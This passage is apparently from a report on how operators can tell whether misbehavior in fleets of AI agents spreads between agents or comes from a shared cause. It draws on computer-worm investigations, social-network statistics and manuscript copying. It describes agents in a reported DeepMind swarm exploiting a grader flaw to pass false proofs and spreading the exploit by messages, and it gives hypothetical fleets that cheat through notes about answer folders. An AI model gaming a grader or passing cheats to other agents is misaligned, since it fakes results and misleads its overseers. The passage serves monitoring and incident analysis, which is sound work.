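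These figures rule out independent discovery at a constant rate, but not at a rate that rose for everyone. By 12:15 the easier problems were probably gone, leaving the agents still working stuck on the hard ones. They ran on the same model, faced the same grader and had the same reason to look for a way around it. If being stuck made each agent about 28 times as likely to find and use the flaw, about 13 others would have cheated without any influence from prover-theta.

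But some of the pressure came from the cheaters. Solved problems disappeared from the pool, and honest agents saw others finish in a fraction of the time. Some honest agents gave up after cheaters repeatedly claimed problems they were still trying to prove. This pressure counts as contagion, while pressure from the hard problems alone is a common cause. Both would have risen during the same 27 minutes.

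DeepMind's case for contagion rests on how the exploit spread as well as how fast. It reports that the exploit spread through the shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents saw false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the ban on cheating was a bluff. This evidence is strongest for the five converts. Some of the nine exploiters may have found the flaw themselves. Prover-rho, a whistleblower, wrote "I discovered the exploit", which could mean either that it found the flaw or that it noticed others using it.

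The burst ended because the problems ran out, so we can't conclude that the 62 agents that never noticed the exploit would have resisted it. Of the 38 that did notice, 14 (37 percent) cheated. The rate across the whole swarm might have been closer to that if there had been more problems to solve.

Repeating the run would make the timing more informative. If pressure from hard problems drives the cheating, the burst should begin at about the same stage of every run, when the easier problems run out. If the burst depends on one agent's discovery, it should begin early in some runs and late in others, and some runs should have no burst.

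### Models of self-exciting failures

Statisticians have models for events that cause further events. In a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process after the statistician Alan Hawkes, the rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × ω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. New events arise on their own at the background rate μ. Each event then causes α further events on average, and ω sets how quickly its influence fades. Seismologists use models of this type for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For misbehaving agents, α plays the role of the reproduction number.

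The rival model has a shared rate that changes over time, λ(t) = μ(t), and earlier events do not affect it. The rate might jump when a test program breaks and fall when someone repairs it. An investigator can fit both models to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest.

The comparison can go badly wrong if the self-exciting model has a constant background rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that sometimes encountered a trigger, the daily count of failures had a mean of 39.5 and a variance of about 16,556. In a self-exciting process with a constant background, the variance of the counts over long periods is the mean divided by (1 − α)², so these figures give an α of about 0.95. An investigator using this model would conclude that only about two failures a day arose independently and that agents caught the rest from each other, although the agents had no contact.

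The opposite error can occur if the investigator lets the background rate change freely from minute to minute. The rate can then follow every burst in the data, and the estimate of α will fall toward zero even if the agents were copying each other. To separate contagion from common cause, investigators usually have to assume that shared conditions change more slowly than agents influence each other. This assumption can fail for AI agents, because a shared test program can break in an instant and a stored message can take days to have an effect.

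The models also need more data than many incidents provide. Only about 14 agents cheated in the DeepMind swarm, and each gave just one first act to fit. The simple version assumes an unlimited supply of agents, so the investigator has to lower the rate as fewer agents remain that have not yet misbehaved. The background rate also has to account for batch launches and shutdowns.

A second, isolated fleet would help more than a better formula. If it runs at the same time on the same tasks, its failures can be used to estimate μ(t) without assuming how fast conditions can change.

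## How security investigators tell a worm from mass exploitation

When thousands of machines are compromised at once, security investigators have to work out whether the cause was a worm or mass exploitation. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help, so it spreads by contagion. In mass exploitation, one attacker uses a flaw in popular software to attack each machine separately, so the attacker is a common cause. Finding the flaw does not settle the question, because both depend on it. But investigators can often capture the malicious program, read its code and compare it with records of network traffic, so the answer is known in many cases.

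| Evidence | A worm | Mass exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacted the victim | A machine that fell earlier | The attacker's machines |
| What the victim does next | Contacts new machines | Waits for the attacker's commands |
| New victims per hour | Rise as victims accumulate | Depend on the attacker's effort |
| Program left on the victim | Contains code that copies it to others | Needs no such code |

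Any one row can mislead. For example, an attacker can route attacks through machines they broke into earlier, and the victim's log will then show another victim as the source even if there is no worm.

### Victims that look for new victims

In July 2001 the Code Red worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, observed it mainly through a block of internet addresses that contained no vulnerable computers. The block covered 1/256 of all addresses, so a machine that contacted addresses at random would soon hit it. Even before the worm, between 100 and 600 machines probed the block every two hours, so the researchers needed a rule for identifying infections. For the main outbreak, they counted a machine as infected if it sent at least two web connection requests to nonexistent computers. More than 359,000 machines met this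 test in under 14 hours on July 19.

An earlier version of the worm had spread slowly because its random number generator always started from the same value, so every infected machine probed the same addresses in the same order. Moore and colleagues reproduced these address lists from the worm's code and found that none included the first three machines to probe their block. Since no infected machine would have contacted those three, the researchers believe someone planted the worm on them to start the outbreak.

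The July 19 version of Code Red gave each infected machine its own random list of addresses to attack. Its growth fit the logistic equation reasonably well, and differed from it because owners repaired some machines and the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight.

On August 4 an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began using the same flaw. The number of machines probing the researchers' block did not change, because both worms infected the same population. Without packet contents (packets are the small units in which data crosses a network), the researchers could not tell which worm a machine had. CodeRedII also waited a day before spreading, so the logs from around the time a machine began attacking others showed nothing unusual.

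Even counting the victims was difficult. Between August 2 and August 16 the researchers saw two million addresses spreading the first worm, but only about 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes. Many internet providers periodically gave the same computer a new address, which made it look like a new victim.

### Growth that outran the network

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

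At a constant 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The real worm slowed down because its own traffic filled the networks it spread through. The logistic model matched the data extremely well until the rate of probes suddenly leveled off, with machines still left to infect. So data that stop fitting the curve are not good evidence against a worm. The spread of a bad idea through a fleet of agents might slow in the same way if the operator limits how many requests the agents can make per minute.

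### Reconstructing Witty from its random numbers

The Witty worm of March 2004 infected about 12,000 computers through a flaw in Internet Security Systems' security products. According to *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004), most of the vulnerable machines were infected after about 45 minutes. An average infected machine sent 357 packets a second. At that rate, one machine would need about 139 days to try each of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses once. Without a list of targets or a very large number of machines, an attacker could not have infected them that quickly alone, so the victims must have been attacking each other.

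Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, worked out who had probably infected whom. The Witty worm chose its targets with a simple random-number generator in which each number determines the next. From a single captured packet, the researchers could recover the state of the sender's generator. With more packets they could also find its starting value, and then list every packet the machine had sent, including those that never reached their monitors. When a new victim appeared, they checked which infected machines had sent it a packet in the previous ten seconds. The chance that more than one had done so was about 1 percent, so they could usually identify one likely infector.

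The formula also produced something close to a natural experiment. Because of the way Witty built addresses from its random numbers, it never contacted about 10 percent of all addresses and contacted another 10 percent twice as often as the rest. Among the machines it infected in the first 75 minutes, it had infected half of the doubly contacted ones after 1,000 seconds, but only about a third of those contacted at the normal rate. Addresses it never contacted made up only 3.2 percent of the victims, whereas an attack unrelated to the worm's random numbers should have produced about 10 percent. The machines' owners did not choose their group, so homophily cannot explain the difference.

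One source did not follow the formula. It sent packets of a fixed size to a narrow set of addresses, and it appeared near the start of the outbreak but not before. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was very probably the machine from which the attacker launched the worm, running a separate, badly tested program. They traced it to a European internet provider and gave its address to law enforcement.

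Researchers disagree about how the worm got from that machine to its first victims. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, and estimated that a single copy of the worm had less than a 1 in 10^607 chance of finding them at random. They concluded that the attacker either had a list of vulnerable machines or had already broken into them. Kumar and colleagues traced 110 of the early victims to one US military installation and thought the list was more likely, because these machines ran the ordinary worm and not the launch program.

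Errata Security (2014), a security blog, argues that the early victims infected each other. Some of the vulnerable products monitored all traffic on a network link and could be infected by a packet addressed to any machine on it. A monitor watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to be hit as a computer with one address, but the 1 in 10^607 figure was calculated as if each victim had a single address. Kumar and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it, because many of the early victims' local address blocks received no worm packets before those victims began to attack. Errata Security replies in effect that the monitors were on Army networks elsewhere and only their addresses came from the installation. If so, the lack of packets to the local block doesn't rule out infection by the worm.

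The blog's main evidence is the padding in the packets. Witty padded each packet to a random length with bytes from the sender's memory, and later victims copied part of that padding. The launch program's packets were too short to contain any, so every machine it infected directly would have added its own. If it had infected a hundred machines from a list, there should have been about a hundred different versions of the padding, but the blog found two. It also traced four generations of infection within the first third of a second. This evidence bears more directly on who infected whom than the timing does, though it comes from a blog post, not a reviewed paper. If the blog is right, the burst that looked like one source striking 110 machines at once was mostly contagion, which spread too fast to show up in ten-second intervals.

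### One group and one flaw

The attacks on MOVEit Transfer, a program that organizations use to exchange files, were mass exploitation. According to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, a criminal group called CL0P began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the program on May 27, 2023. The group installed a small program on each server that waited for password-protected commands and helped steal data. CISA lists functions for retrieving files and creating or deleting user accounts, among others, but none for finding or attacking other servers.

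Knowing who the attackers were would not have shown whether this was a worm or mass exploitation. Their toolkit included SDBot, a program that copies itself to shared network folders and removable drives. But when they attacked another file transfer product, GoAnywhere, earlier in 2023, investigators found no sign that they had moved from it into the victims' wider networks.

MOVEit's victim count nevertheless grew for months, which could look like an epidemic. A threat analyst at the security company Emsisoft had tracked about 270 affected organizations by July, according to TechTarget, and the company's count later passed 2,000. Cybersecurity Dive put the total above 2,700 by the start of 2024. It estimated that about 100 initial break-ins accounted for nearly 2,300 of these, and that 84 percent of the known victims were affected through outside vendors. Some were three or four steps removed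 from the software. For example, a company might lose staff records because its payroll provider, or a supplier of that provider, used MOVEit.

So the victims were connected, and the list of them grew over time, without one victim attacking the next. Much of the growth reflected when organizations discovered or disclosed a loss. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* counted victims using breach notifications, company filings and other disclosures. It also used claims from CL0P's own website, which is why TechTarget calls the count an estimate. An operator who plots when reviewers found each agent's misbehavior, instead of when it happened, could likewise mistake late discovery for spread.

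### An update that started a worm

NotPetya combined the two mechanisms. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. Once inside a company, NotPetya copied itself to other computers on the internal network, including ones that had never run M.E.Doc.

NotPetya spread to computers that had never installed the update, whereas in the CrowdStrike outage a computer without the Falcon software was in no danger from its neighbors. Suppose a company has 2,000 computers, five of which run the accounting software. All five install the update at 10:00, and by noon 1,600 computers are unusable. The update infected five of these directly, and the malware then spread to the other 1,595. An investigator who noticed that every affected company used the same accounting software would correctly identify the source, but withdrawing the update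 at 10:05 would not have saved the other 1,595 computers.

A fleet of agents could fail the same way if a web page prompted five agents to cheat and the rest copied the notes those five left behind. Agents that cheated without seeing the page would be equivalent to the computers without accounting software, provided they would not have cheated unprompted.

### What carries over to AI agents

That proviso is the most important difference. Even a vulnerable computer does not write Slammer's 376 bytes of code by itself. In the notation used earlier, Y(∅, c) is always 0 for a worm, so every infection beyond the machines the attacker seeded is contagion. Finding Slammer on 600 computers therefore shows that each received a copy from somewhere. An agent can open a forbidden folder without receiving a message from anyone, so finding that act in 600 agents does not show that it spread.

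Investigators learn less from reading a payload when its targets are AI agents. The program on the MOVEit servers could not spread without code for doing so, but a note that gives the location of an answer file can spread without any instruction to pass it on, because an agent that finds it useful may decide to tell its teammates. Exposure is also weaker evidence of infection, since an agent can ignore a note, while a vulnerable computer that received a working Witty packet was generally infected.

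The Witty worm chose its targets at random, so a machine's exposure was nearly independent of its traits, whereas agents usually choose what they read. Some worms did not choose at random either. CodeRedII sent most of its probes to addresses similar to the infected machine's own, where other machines were more likely to run the same software. A cluster of victims in one company could therefore reflect both local contact and shared susceptibility.

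Some of these methods also work for AI agents. Moore and colleagues identified the planted Code Red machines by working out which machines the worm could have reached. An operator can likewise list everything an agent could have read before it misbehaved. If nothing on the list came from another agent, the operator can rule out contagion in that case. However, Moore and colleagues could determine the worm's exact targets from its code, while an operator may not know every path between agents.

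The dispute over Witty's first seconds shows why logs need precise times. If agents can pass a note along in two minutes and the log records only the hour of each failure, several generations can share one timestamp, and the result will look like a common trigger. The log also needs an ID for each agent that stays the same across restarts, or the operator will overcount agents, just as researchers overcounted infected computers whose addresses changed. Kumar and colleagues could usually find one likely infector because a second packet to the same machine within ten seconds was rare, but an agent that opens a page with 50 posts has 50 possible sources at once.

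## Whether failures follow the lines of contact

If misbehavior spreads from agent to agent, it should appear among agents that read an affected agent's output, and only after they read it. Agents that read no such output should misbehave no more often than usual. If a broken test program is the cause, the failures should not depend on which agents read that output. An operator with good logs can check which pattern the failures fit.

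The difficulty is that agents in contact may have been alike beforehand, as Shalizi and Thomas explain with their causal graph. A famous study of friends and body weight had the same problem, and researchers argued over it for years. Most of the checks an operator can run on agents come from that argument.

### Obesity among friends in Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study has examined families in Massachusetts every few years for decades. To keep track of participants, its staff recorded their relatives and at least one close friend. Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used these records to build a network of 12,067 people. They compared it with versions that had the same connections and the same number of obese people, but with obesity assigned at random. In the real network, the risk of obesity among people directly connected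 to an obese person was about 45 percent higher than in the random versions. The excess was about 20 percent at two steps and 10 percent at three, and it disappeared at four.

Christakis and Fowler recognized that homophily or shared surroundings could produce this kind of clustering. They therefore predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from that person's obesity at the previous one and a friend's obesity at both. The friend's earlier weight was meant to account for homophily, and the later weight to show influence. A person's risk of becoming obese rose by 57 percent when a friend they had named became obese, and by 171 percent when the two had named each other. When only the friend had done the naming, there was no statistically meaningful rise.

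Christakis and Fowler based their argument for influence largely on this difference. If their surroundings had made both friends gain weight, it should not matter who named whom. But people presumably esteem the friends they name, and may come to accept weight gain in them. Christakis and Fowler added that weight gain in an immediate neighbor had no effect, and that distant friends resembled each other as much as nearby ones, which counts against local causes such as a new restaurant. Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, interprets the finding about distance as a sign of homophily, since friends who rarely meet have less chance to influence each other.

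### Why the direction of friendship proved little

Lyons also objects that the estimates were too uncertain to compare. The 57 percent estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 123 percent, and the estimate in the other direction was 13 percent, with an interval from about −28 to 68 percent. Each estimate lies inside the other's interval, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even a clear difference would not have settled the question, because two people can be friends without being each other's closest match. In Ogburn's example of the injured runners, Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee goes to a support group and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury. Lee therefore has more in common with Lou, whom Lee named, than with Pat, who named Lee. Lee's weight will follow Lou's more closely than Pat's even if none of the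 three influences the others.

Shalizi and Thomas produced the same effect in a simulation of 400 people who had no influence on each other. Each person had a hidden trait, mostly knew people with similar values of it, and named one friend, favoring people near the middle of the trait's range. An outcome such as weight rose faster in people with higher values of the trait. In about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, the difference between the two directions had the sign expected under contagion, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased test. They explain that the argument fails when the people who get named differ systematically from those who name them and the relation between trait and outcome varies over the trait's range.

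The direction of influence is easier to establish from agents' logs than from lists of friends. If agent A opened a file by agent B, and B never read anything A wrote, any influence between them can only have run from B to A. But the agents whose notes get read may still differ from their readers. They may have started earlier, or got stuck sooner and had more problems to report.

### Acne, headaches and height

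*Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) applied the usual method for finding social network effects to traits that friends are unlikely to give each other. The data covered between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents who had each named a friend. Having a friend with acne multiplied the odds of acne by 1.62, and having a friend with headaches multiplied the odds of headaches by 1.47. An extra inch in a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in one's own. All three effects shrank and lost statistical significance after adjusting for the friends' shared surroundings.

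The acne and headache results are weak because their confidence intervals, 0.91 to 2.89 and 0.93 to 2.33, both include 1, which means no effect. Lyons reports that Christakis and Fowler replied that their critics had found only insignificant results. But the height result was significant, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.26. Since the method makes height look contagious, its results on obesity can't be trusted without further checks.

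Statisticians call a trait used in this way a placebo outcome, or a negative control. A contact can also serve as a control. *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis* (Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study by Elwert and Christakis of whether a wife's death raises her husband's risk of dying. Spouses tend to be alike, so the husband of a woman who dies young may have been in poor health anyway. Elwert and Christakis therefore also looked at ex-wives, assuming that a man resembles his former wife too. Men's mortality rose significantly after the death of a current wife but not after the death of an ex-wife, so similarity alone probably does not explain the rise.

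In their analysis of the Framingham data, Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume that a friend's weight cannot affect a person's weight measured at the same examination. Christakis and Fowler had taken the friend's obesity at the same examination as their sign of influence. Because the examinations were years apart, it is hard to say which treatment is right. Thomas (2012), in *The Social Contagion Hypothesis*, remained pessimistic about using simultaneous observations to show that a health outcome is contagious.

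Friends may still affect each other's health. Carrell, Hoekstra and West, in *Is Poor Fitness Contagious?*, studied people who were randomly assigned to peer groups and so could not have sought out people like themselves. Their peers' fitness had an effect 40 to 70 percent as large as that of their own earlier fitness.

### Matching exposed with unexposed

Another response is to compare similar individuals. Shalizi and Thomas describe how Aral and colleagues (2009) studied the adoption of an online service among users of an instant messaging network. They paired users who had a contact on the service with users who had none but were similar on 46 recorded characteristics. If the pairs are truly alike, any remaining difference in adoption comes from influence, but if an unrecorded trait affects both friendship and adoption, the method counts its effect as contagion.

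An operator of agents can match on much more, including everything an agent did before its first contact.

### A comparison built from read logs

The operator first builds a contact graph. Each time text written by one agent entered another agent's context, the operator records the writer, the reader, the item and the time. This includes opening a page that quotes another agent's note.

The operator next sorts agents into exposed and unexposed, and timing can distort the comparison. An agent that cheats five minutes after launch has had little chance to read anything, so it will usually be counted as unexposed. One way to avoid this distortion is to pick a time, say noon, and consider only agents that have not yet cheated. Those that have read a cheater's note by then are exposed. The operator then counts how many agents in each group cheat in the next hour, which is short enough that few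 agents change groups.

Counting an agent as exposed from its first read onward is safer than counting only the agents still reading later. *The "Unfriending" Problem* (2010) tested Christakis and Fowler's model on simulated friendships. The model's estimates of influence were unbiased when friendships ended regardless of similarity, but too high when dissimilar friends were more likely to part. Similarly, agents that find nothing useful in a shared folder stop opening it, so the remaining readers are the ones inclined to use its contents.

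In a hypothetical fleet, 2,000 agents on one model version had not cheated by noon. Half had a hard task and half an easy one.

| Task | Exposed agents | Exposed that cheated | Unexposed agents | Unexposed that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 800 | 560 (70%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Easy | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Agents with the hard task both read more notes and cheated more, so comparing the totals in the bottom row overstates the effect of reading a cheater's note. In that row, exposed agents cheated at nearly four times the rate of unexposed agents. If the exposed agents had cheated at the overall unexposed rate of 16 percent, 160 would have done so, leaving 440 cases to attribute to the notes. At the unexposed rates for each task, 340 would have cheated (800 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.1), leaving 260 cases.

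The operator can then check an outcome that cannot have spread between agents. Suppose every agent first tested its program a few minutes after launch, before any notes existed. On the easy task, this test failed equally often for exposed and unexposed agents. On the hard task, it failed for 500 of the 800 exposed agents but only 50 of the 200 unexposed ones. The agents that went on to read cheaters' notes were therefore already doing worse on the hard task, so adjusting for task alone does not make the comparison fair.

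Matching agents on the first test corrects part of the error. Among hard-task agents that failed it, 85 percent of the exposed and 70 percent of the unexposed cheated. Among those that passed, the figures were 45 and 30 percent. Without the notes, we would now expect 440 cheaters among the exposed agents with the hard task (350 that failed the test and 90 that passed) and 20 among those with the easy one. The notes then account for 140 cases, about a third of the original estimate of 440. Another unnoticed difference between the groups could lower the estimate further.

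The placebo has to depend on the trait the investigator is worried about. Whether an agent's ID ends in an odd digit cannot spread either, but it would pass the check however badly the groups were matched. Matching on anything that happened after the first read is also a mistake. If a note full of complaints makes agents give up on honest attempts, the failed attempts that follow are part of its effect, and adjusting for them would hide some of the contagion.

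The log also allows a version of the ex-wife check. Some agents first opened a cheater's note between one and two o'clock. They had not read it between noon and one, so in that hour they should have cheated no more often than similar agents that never opened one. If they did cheat more often, then agents already inclined to cheat are more likely to open the notes. If they did not, the result is less informative, because an agent that cheats at 12:30 may finish its task and never open a note.

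### Shuffling the failure times

The regressions behind the obesity study assumed that the residuals, the variation the model left unexplained, were independent from person to person. In a later talk, Ogburn (2022) reported tests of the Framingham data that found dependence across the network in the outcome, the predictor and the residuals. The outcomes of agents in one fleet are also correlated, so formulas that assume independence would give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

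A shuffle test avoids those formulas. The operator keeps the contact graph and the list of agents that cheated, and randomly reassigns the cheating times among those agents. In each of thousands of shuffles, the operator counts the cases in which a reader cheated after the agent whose note it had read. If the real count is higher than in nearly all the shuffles, the order of the failures is related to the reading. Christakis and Fowler instead shuffled which people were obese, which destroys any clustering, including clustering due to homophily. Shuffling only the times keeps the same agents as cheaters, so a fixed trait that makes both reader and writer likely to cheat is present in every shuffle.

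How strongly the order of failures points to contagion depends on the shape of the graph. Suppose five agents cheated, and each of the last four had read the notes of the one before it in a line. Five agents can fail in 120 different orders, so if the order had nothing to do with reading, it would match the line once in 120 tries. If four of the agents had instead all read the notes of the fifth, the fifth would fail first by luck once in five tries. Even with 99 readers, a single writer comes first by luck once in 100 tries, so a hundred failures that all trace to one note are weaker evidence on this test than five in a line. Ten separate pairs of writer and reader give much stronger evidence, since all ten writers would fail before their readers by luck only once in 1,024 tries.

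The shuffle is valid only if any of the cheaters could have failed at any of the recorded times, which is false when agents start in batches. If the morning batch writes notes and the afternoon batch reads them, the writers will fail first whether or not the notes matter. Shuffling only among agents launched together fixes this, but it discards every contact between batches. The problem is harder to fix when faster agents both write most of the notes and reach a broken test program first. Their readers then fail at the same program later, in the order of reading, and the shuffle will wrongly indicate contagion even if the notes had no effect.

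### Contacts missing from the log

All these comparisons depend on a complete record of contact, which the Framingham researchers did not have. According to Lyons, the analysis generally included less than a quarter of the friends that participants named, because the rest were not in the study. He adds that two friends of the same person are often friends themselves, but appear two steps apart if their friendship is missing from the record. Obesity's apparent reach of three steps may come partly from such gaps.

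When agents' logs have gaps, some agents that read a message are counted as non-readers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 agents read a note from an agent that cheated, and 60 percent of them cheat, while 10 percent of the other 500 cheat. The log misses 200 of the readers, perhaps because they fetched the note by an unmonitored route.

| | Agents | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in the log | 300 | 180 (60%) |
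| Agents with no read in the log | 700 | 170 (24%) |
| Agents that truly read nothing | 500 | 50 (10%) |

The true risk ratio is 6, but the log gives about 2.5. The operator would also conclude that 170 of the 350 cheaters had acted without reading anyone's note, when only 50 had. Random gaps like this make contagion look more like a common cause.

Gaps in the contact record that depend on the outcome can do the opposite. An investigator will naturally read the cheaters' transcripts line by line and run a quick search over the rest. The careful reading finds contacts that the search would miss, so the cheaters seem to have read more notes than the honest agents even if both read equally many. This bias disappears if reviewers, whether people or software, check every transcript the same way without information about which agents cheated.

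An operator cannot rule out hidden contacts by relying on the intended design. Wu and colleagues audited 14 evaluation setups and found the shared network described earlier, as well as runs that reused one workspace or the same accounts on the same application, where one run might leave text for another to find days later. Different teams run the same benchmark on different infrastructure, so an operator cannot tell from a benchmark's name whether its runs share anything.

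Unrecorded contact affects the comparison group most. An "isolated" fleet that can reach the main one through a shared folder may show nearly the same failure rate, and the investigator would then credit a common cause. When the log may be incomplete, the operator can estimate how much the gaps could matter. If the log in the example records an estimated 60 percent of readers, the 300 it shows imply 500 in all. If the 200 missing readers cheated as often as the others, they account for 120 of the 170 cheaters with no recorded contact. Removing these readers from the no-contact group leaves the true rate of 50 in 500. If the log recorded 80 percent, the same calculation would give a rate of about 20 percent among agents that read nothing, and readers would appear to cheat 3 times as often as non-readers instead of 6 times.

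## What copied text reveals about who got it from whom

When the log of who read what has gaps, the agents' text may fill some of them. If two agents' notes contain the same odd mistake, one agent may have copied the other, or both may have copied the same source. Manuscript scholars have relied on this kind of evidence since the nineteenth century, and epidemiologists now look for it in the genomes of viruses and bacteria. The evidence is harder to use with copies of one model, because they often make the same mistake without any contact.

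### Shared mistakes in manuscripts

Before printing, people copied texts by hand, and each copyist added mistakes that later copyists repeated. Paolo Chiesa's chapter in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020) explains how scholars use these mistakes. If several manuscripts share a mistake, it probably arose once, in a manuscript from which they all descend. Shared correct readings don't show common descent, because careful copyists working from different manuscripts would also produce them.

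Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Where Seneca wrote "ac talibus" ("and such"), two of them have "actibus", which makes no sense there. Two copyists are unlikely to have made that mistake separately, so both manuscripts probably descend from a lost copy that was not the source of the third. The same two also have the common word "nimium" ("a lot") where Seneca wrote the rarer "mimum", a kind of theater performance. Chiesa gives this match little weight because each copyist could easily have made that mistake alone.

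A useful mistake must also be hard to undo. If a later copyist corrects an obvious slip, the corrected manuscript will seem unrelated to those that still contain the slip. Copyists could also work from two manuscripts at once and use each to correct the other, which removes the evidence of where the text came from. The same thing can easily happen when an agent writes a post with 50 others in its context.

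### From mutations to chains of infection

As a virus multiplies, its genome picks up copying errors, called mutations, which later generations inherit. Researchers can therefore arrange samples from different patients in a tree, where samples that share a mutation usually sit on the same branch. The points where branches split represent ancestors that nobody sampled.

A tree of samples does not show who infected whom. Suppose Ann carries two slightly different strains. She infects Bob with one and Cat with the other, and her doctor happens to sample the strain she gave Cat. The tree will put Ann and Cat together and Bob further away, although Ann infected both. The same tree would result if Bob had infected Ann and Ann had infected Cat. *Bayesian Inference of Infectious Disease Transmission from Whole-Genome Sequence Data* (Didelot, Gardy and Colijn, 2014) allowed for such diversity within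 patients, and its reconstructions of simulated outbreaks remained substantially uncertain even when the pathogen mutated quickly.

Jombart, Cori and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Reconstruction of Disease Outbreaks by Combining Epidemiologic and Genomic Data*, avoided the problem by assuming that each patient carries only one pathogen genome, which is reasonable for many acute infections. Their program, outbreaker, estimates each patient's likely infector from the number of mutations between samples, the sampling dates and the usual time between one infection and the next. It also allows for unsampled infectors.

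In simulated outbreaks among 200 people, where the true chain of transmission was known, the program identified the right source for 70 to 90 percent of cases in most settings. The standard setting had an average of about one mutation per transmission. When the virus did not mutate, the chain was very difficult to infer.

Jombart and colleagues then analyzed 13 genomes from the start of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore and found a well-supported source for half the cases. An earlier study had concluded that one patient brought the disease into Singapore separately. Outbreaker instead placed this patient two steps down the chain from the first known case. The two patients' viruses differed by four mutations. A third patient's virus already had one of the four, so a chain through that patient explains them all without any coincidence.

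Outbreaker also looks for patients whose virus is so different from everyone else's that they probably caught it outside the outbreak. The equivalent among agents would be one that found an exploit unaided and described it in its own way. But Jombart and colleagues warn that genomes alone cannot show whether closely related lineages were introduced separately. Copies of one model are so alike that two independent discoveries could look as if one agent had copied the other.

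Slow mutation can leave too few differences between pathogen genomes to tell individual transmissions apart. Campbell, Cori and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inference of transmission chains using timing of symptoms*, therefore combined genomes and dates with records of who met whom. An operator can similarly combine the agents' text with the read log, even if the log is incomplete.

### Letters and posts that people copied

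Text that people pass on also mutates. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, studied 33 versions of a chain letter collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter threatened readers with misfortune if they did not send it on. People mostly photocopied it, and the researchers think someone retyped it whenever the copies became too faint to read. The 33 versions had 15 different titles and gave an office employee in the story 23 different names.

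To measure how closely two letters were related, Bennett and colleagues used file compression, which saves space by storing repeated passages only once. If C(x) is the compressed size of letter x and C(xy) the size of letters x and y compressed together, the score is

[C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)] / C(xy).

The similarity score is 0 for letters that share nothing and 1 for identical ones. Two notes that compress to 600 bytes each and to 800 bytes together would score 0.5, because 400 of the 800 bytes are shared. The researchers used the scores to build a tree, and letters with the same distinctive feature nearly always ended up on the same branch. In most of the older letters, for example, a General Welch "lost his life", while in the newer ones a Gene Welch "lost his wife".

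Unfamiliar names changed the most, because a typist who misreads "Carlo Dadditt" has no way to notice the mistake. One letter combined details from two distant branches, so Bennett and colleagues concluded that someone had written it using two earlier letters.

They also used the score to look for plagiarism in homework. It flagged two programming assignments as unusually similar, although the instructor could see no obvious copying. After being promised immunity, the students said they had discussed how to tackle the problem but had otherwise worked separately. If so, their conversation made the programs similar without either student copying a line. Among agents, a plan to cheat that spread through conversation would still be contagion, even if no agent copied another's text.

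Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, studied a much larger sample from Facebook, made up of 4,087 texts that users copied and pasted into their own status updates more than 460 million times between 2009 and 2011. For each post, they took the most similarly worded earlier post by one of the user's friends as the source, using the time of posting to break ties. One text about the cost of health care appeared in its main form over 470,000 times, and about 11 percent of all its copies introduced a change.

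At that rate, a text that passes through four people has a 63 percent chance of arriving unchanged (0.89⁴). Exact copies are good evidence of a shared source but little evidence of the route the text took. Changes were also more common at the edges of a text. On average, a four-word sequence from the middle of the most popular version survived in 70 percent of other versions, while its last four words survived in 50 percent.

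Some identical versions did not come from copying. A few texts asked users to add something of their own, such as their place of birth or zodiac sign, and many users from the same large cities independently produced the same new version. Adamic and colleagues found that their model of copying and mutation fit most texts well, but not these. Agents running on the same AI model can likewise produce identical text without copying each other.

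### A tree from four notes

Suppose an operator finds four notes about a folder of answers. The folder actually holds 212 files from job 8816, and the next backup is at 14:20.

| Agent | Note |
|---|---|
| 17 | Answers in kestrel-7. 212 files from job 8816. Backup at 14:20. |
| 23 | Answers in kestrel-7. 212 files from job 8816. Backup at 14:02. |
| 41 | Answers in kestrel-7. 221 files from job 8816. Backup at 14:02. |
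| 58 | Answers in kestrel-7. 212 files from job 8861. Backup at 14:02. |

The operator starts by ignoring the correct details. All four notes name the right folder, but any agent that had opened it could have done so. Agents 23, 41 and 58 all give the same wrong backup time, 14:02. If that mistake arose only once, the three notes have a common source that also gave that time.

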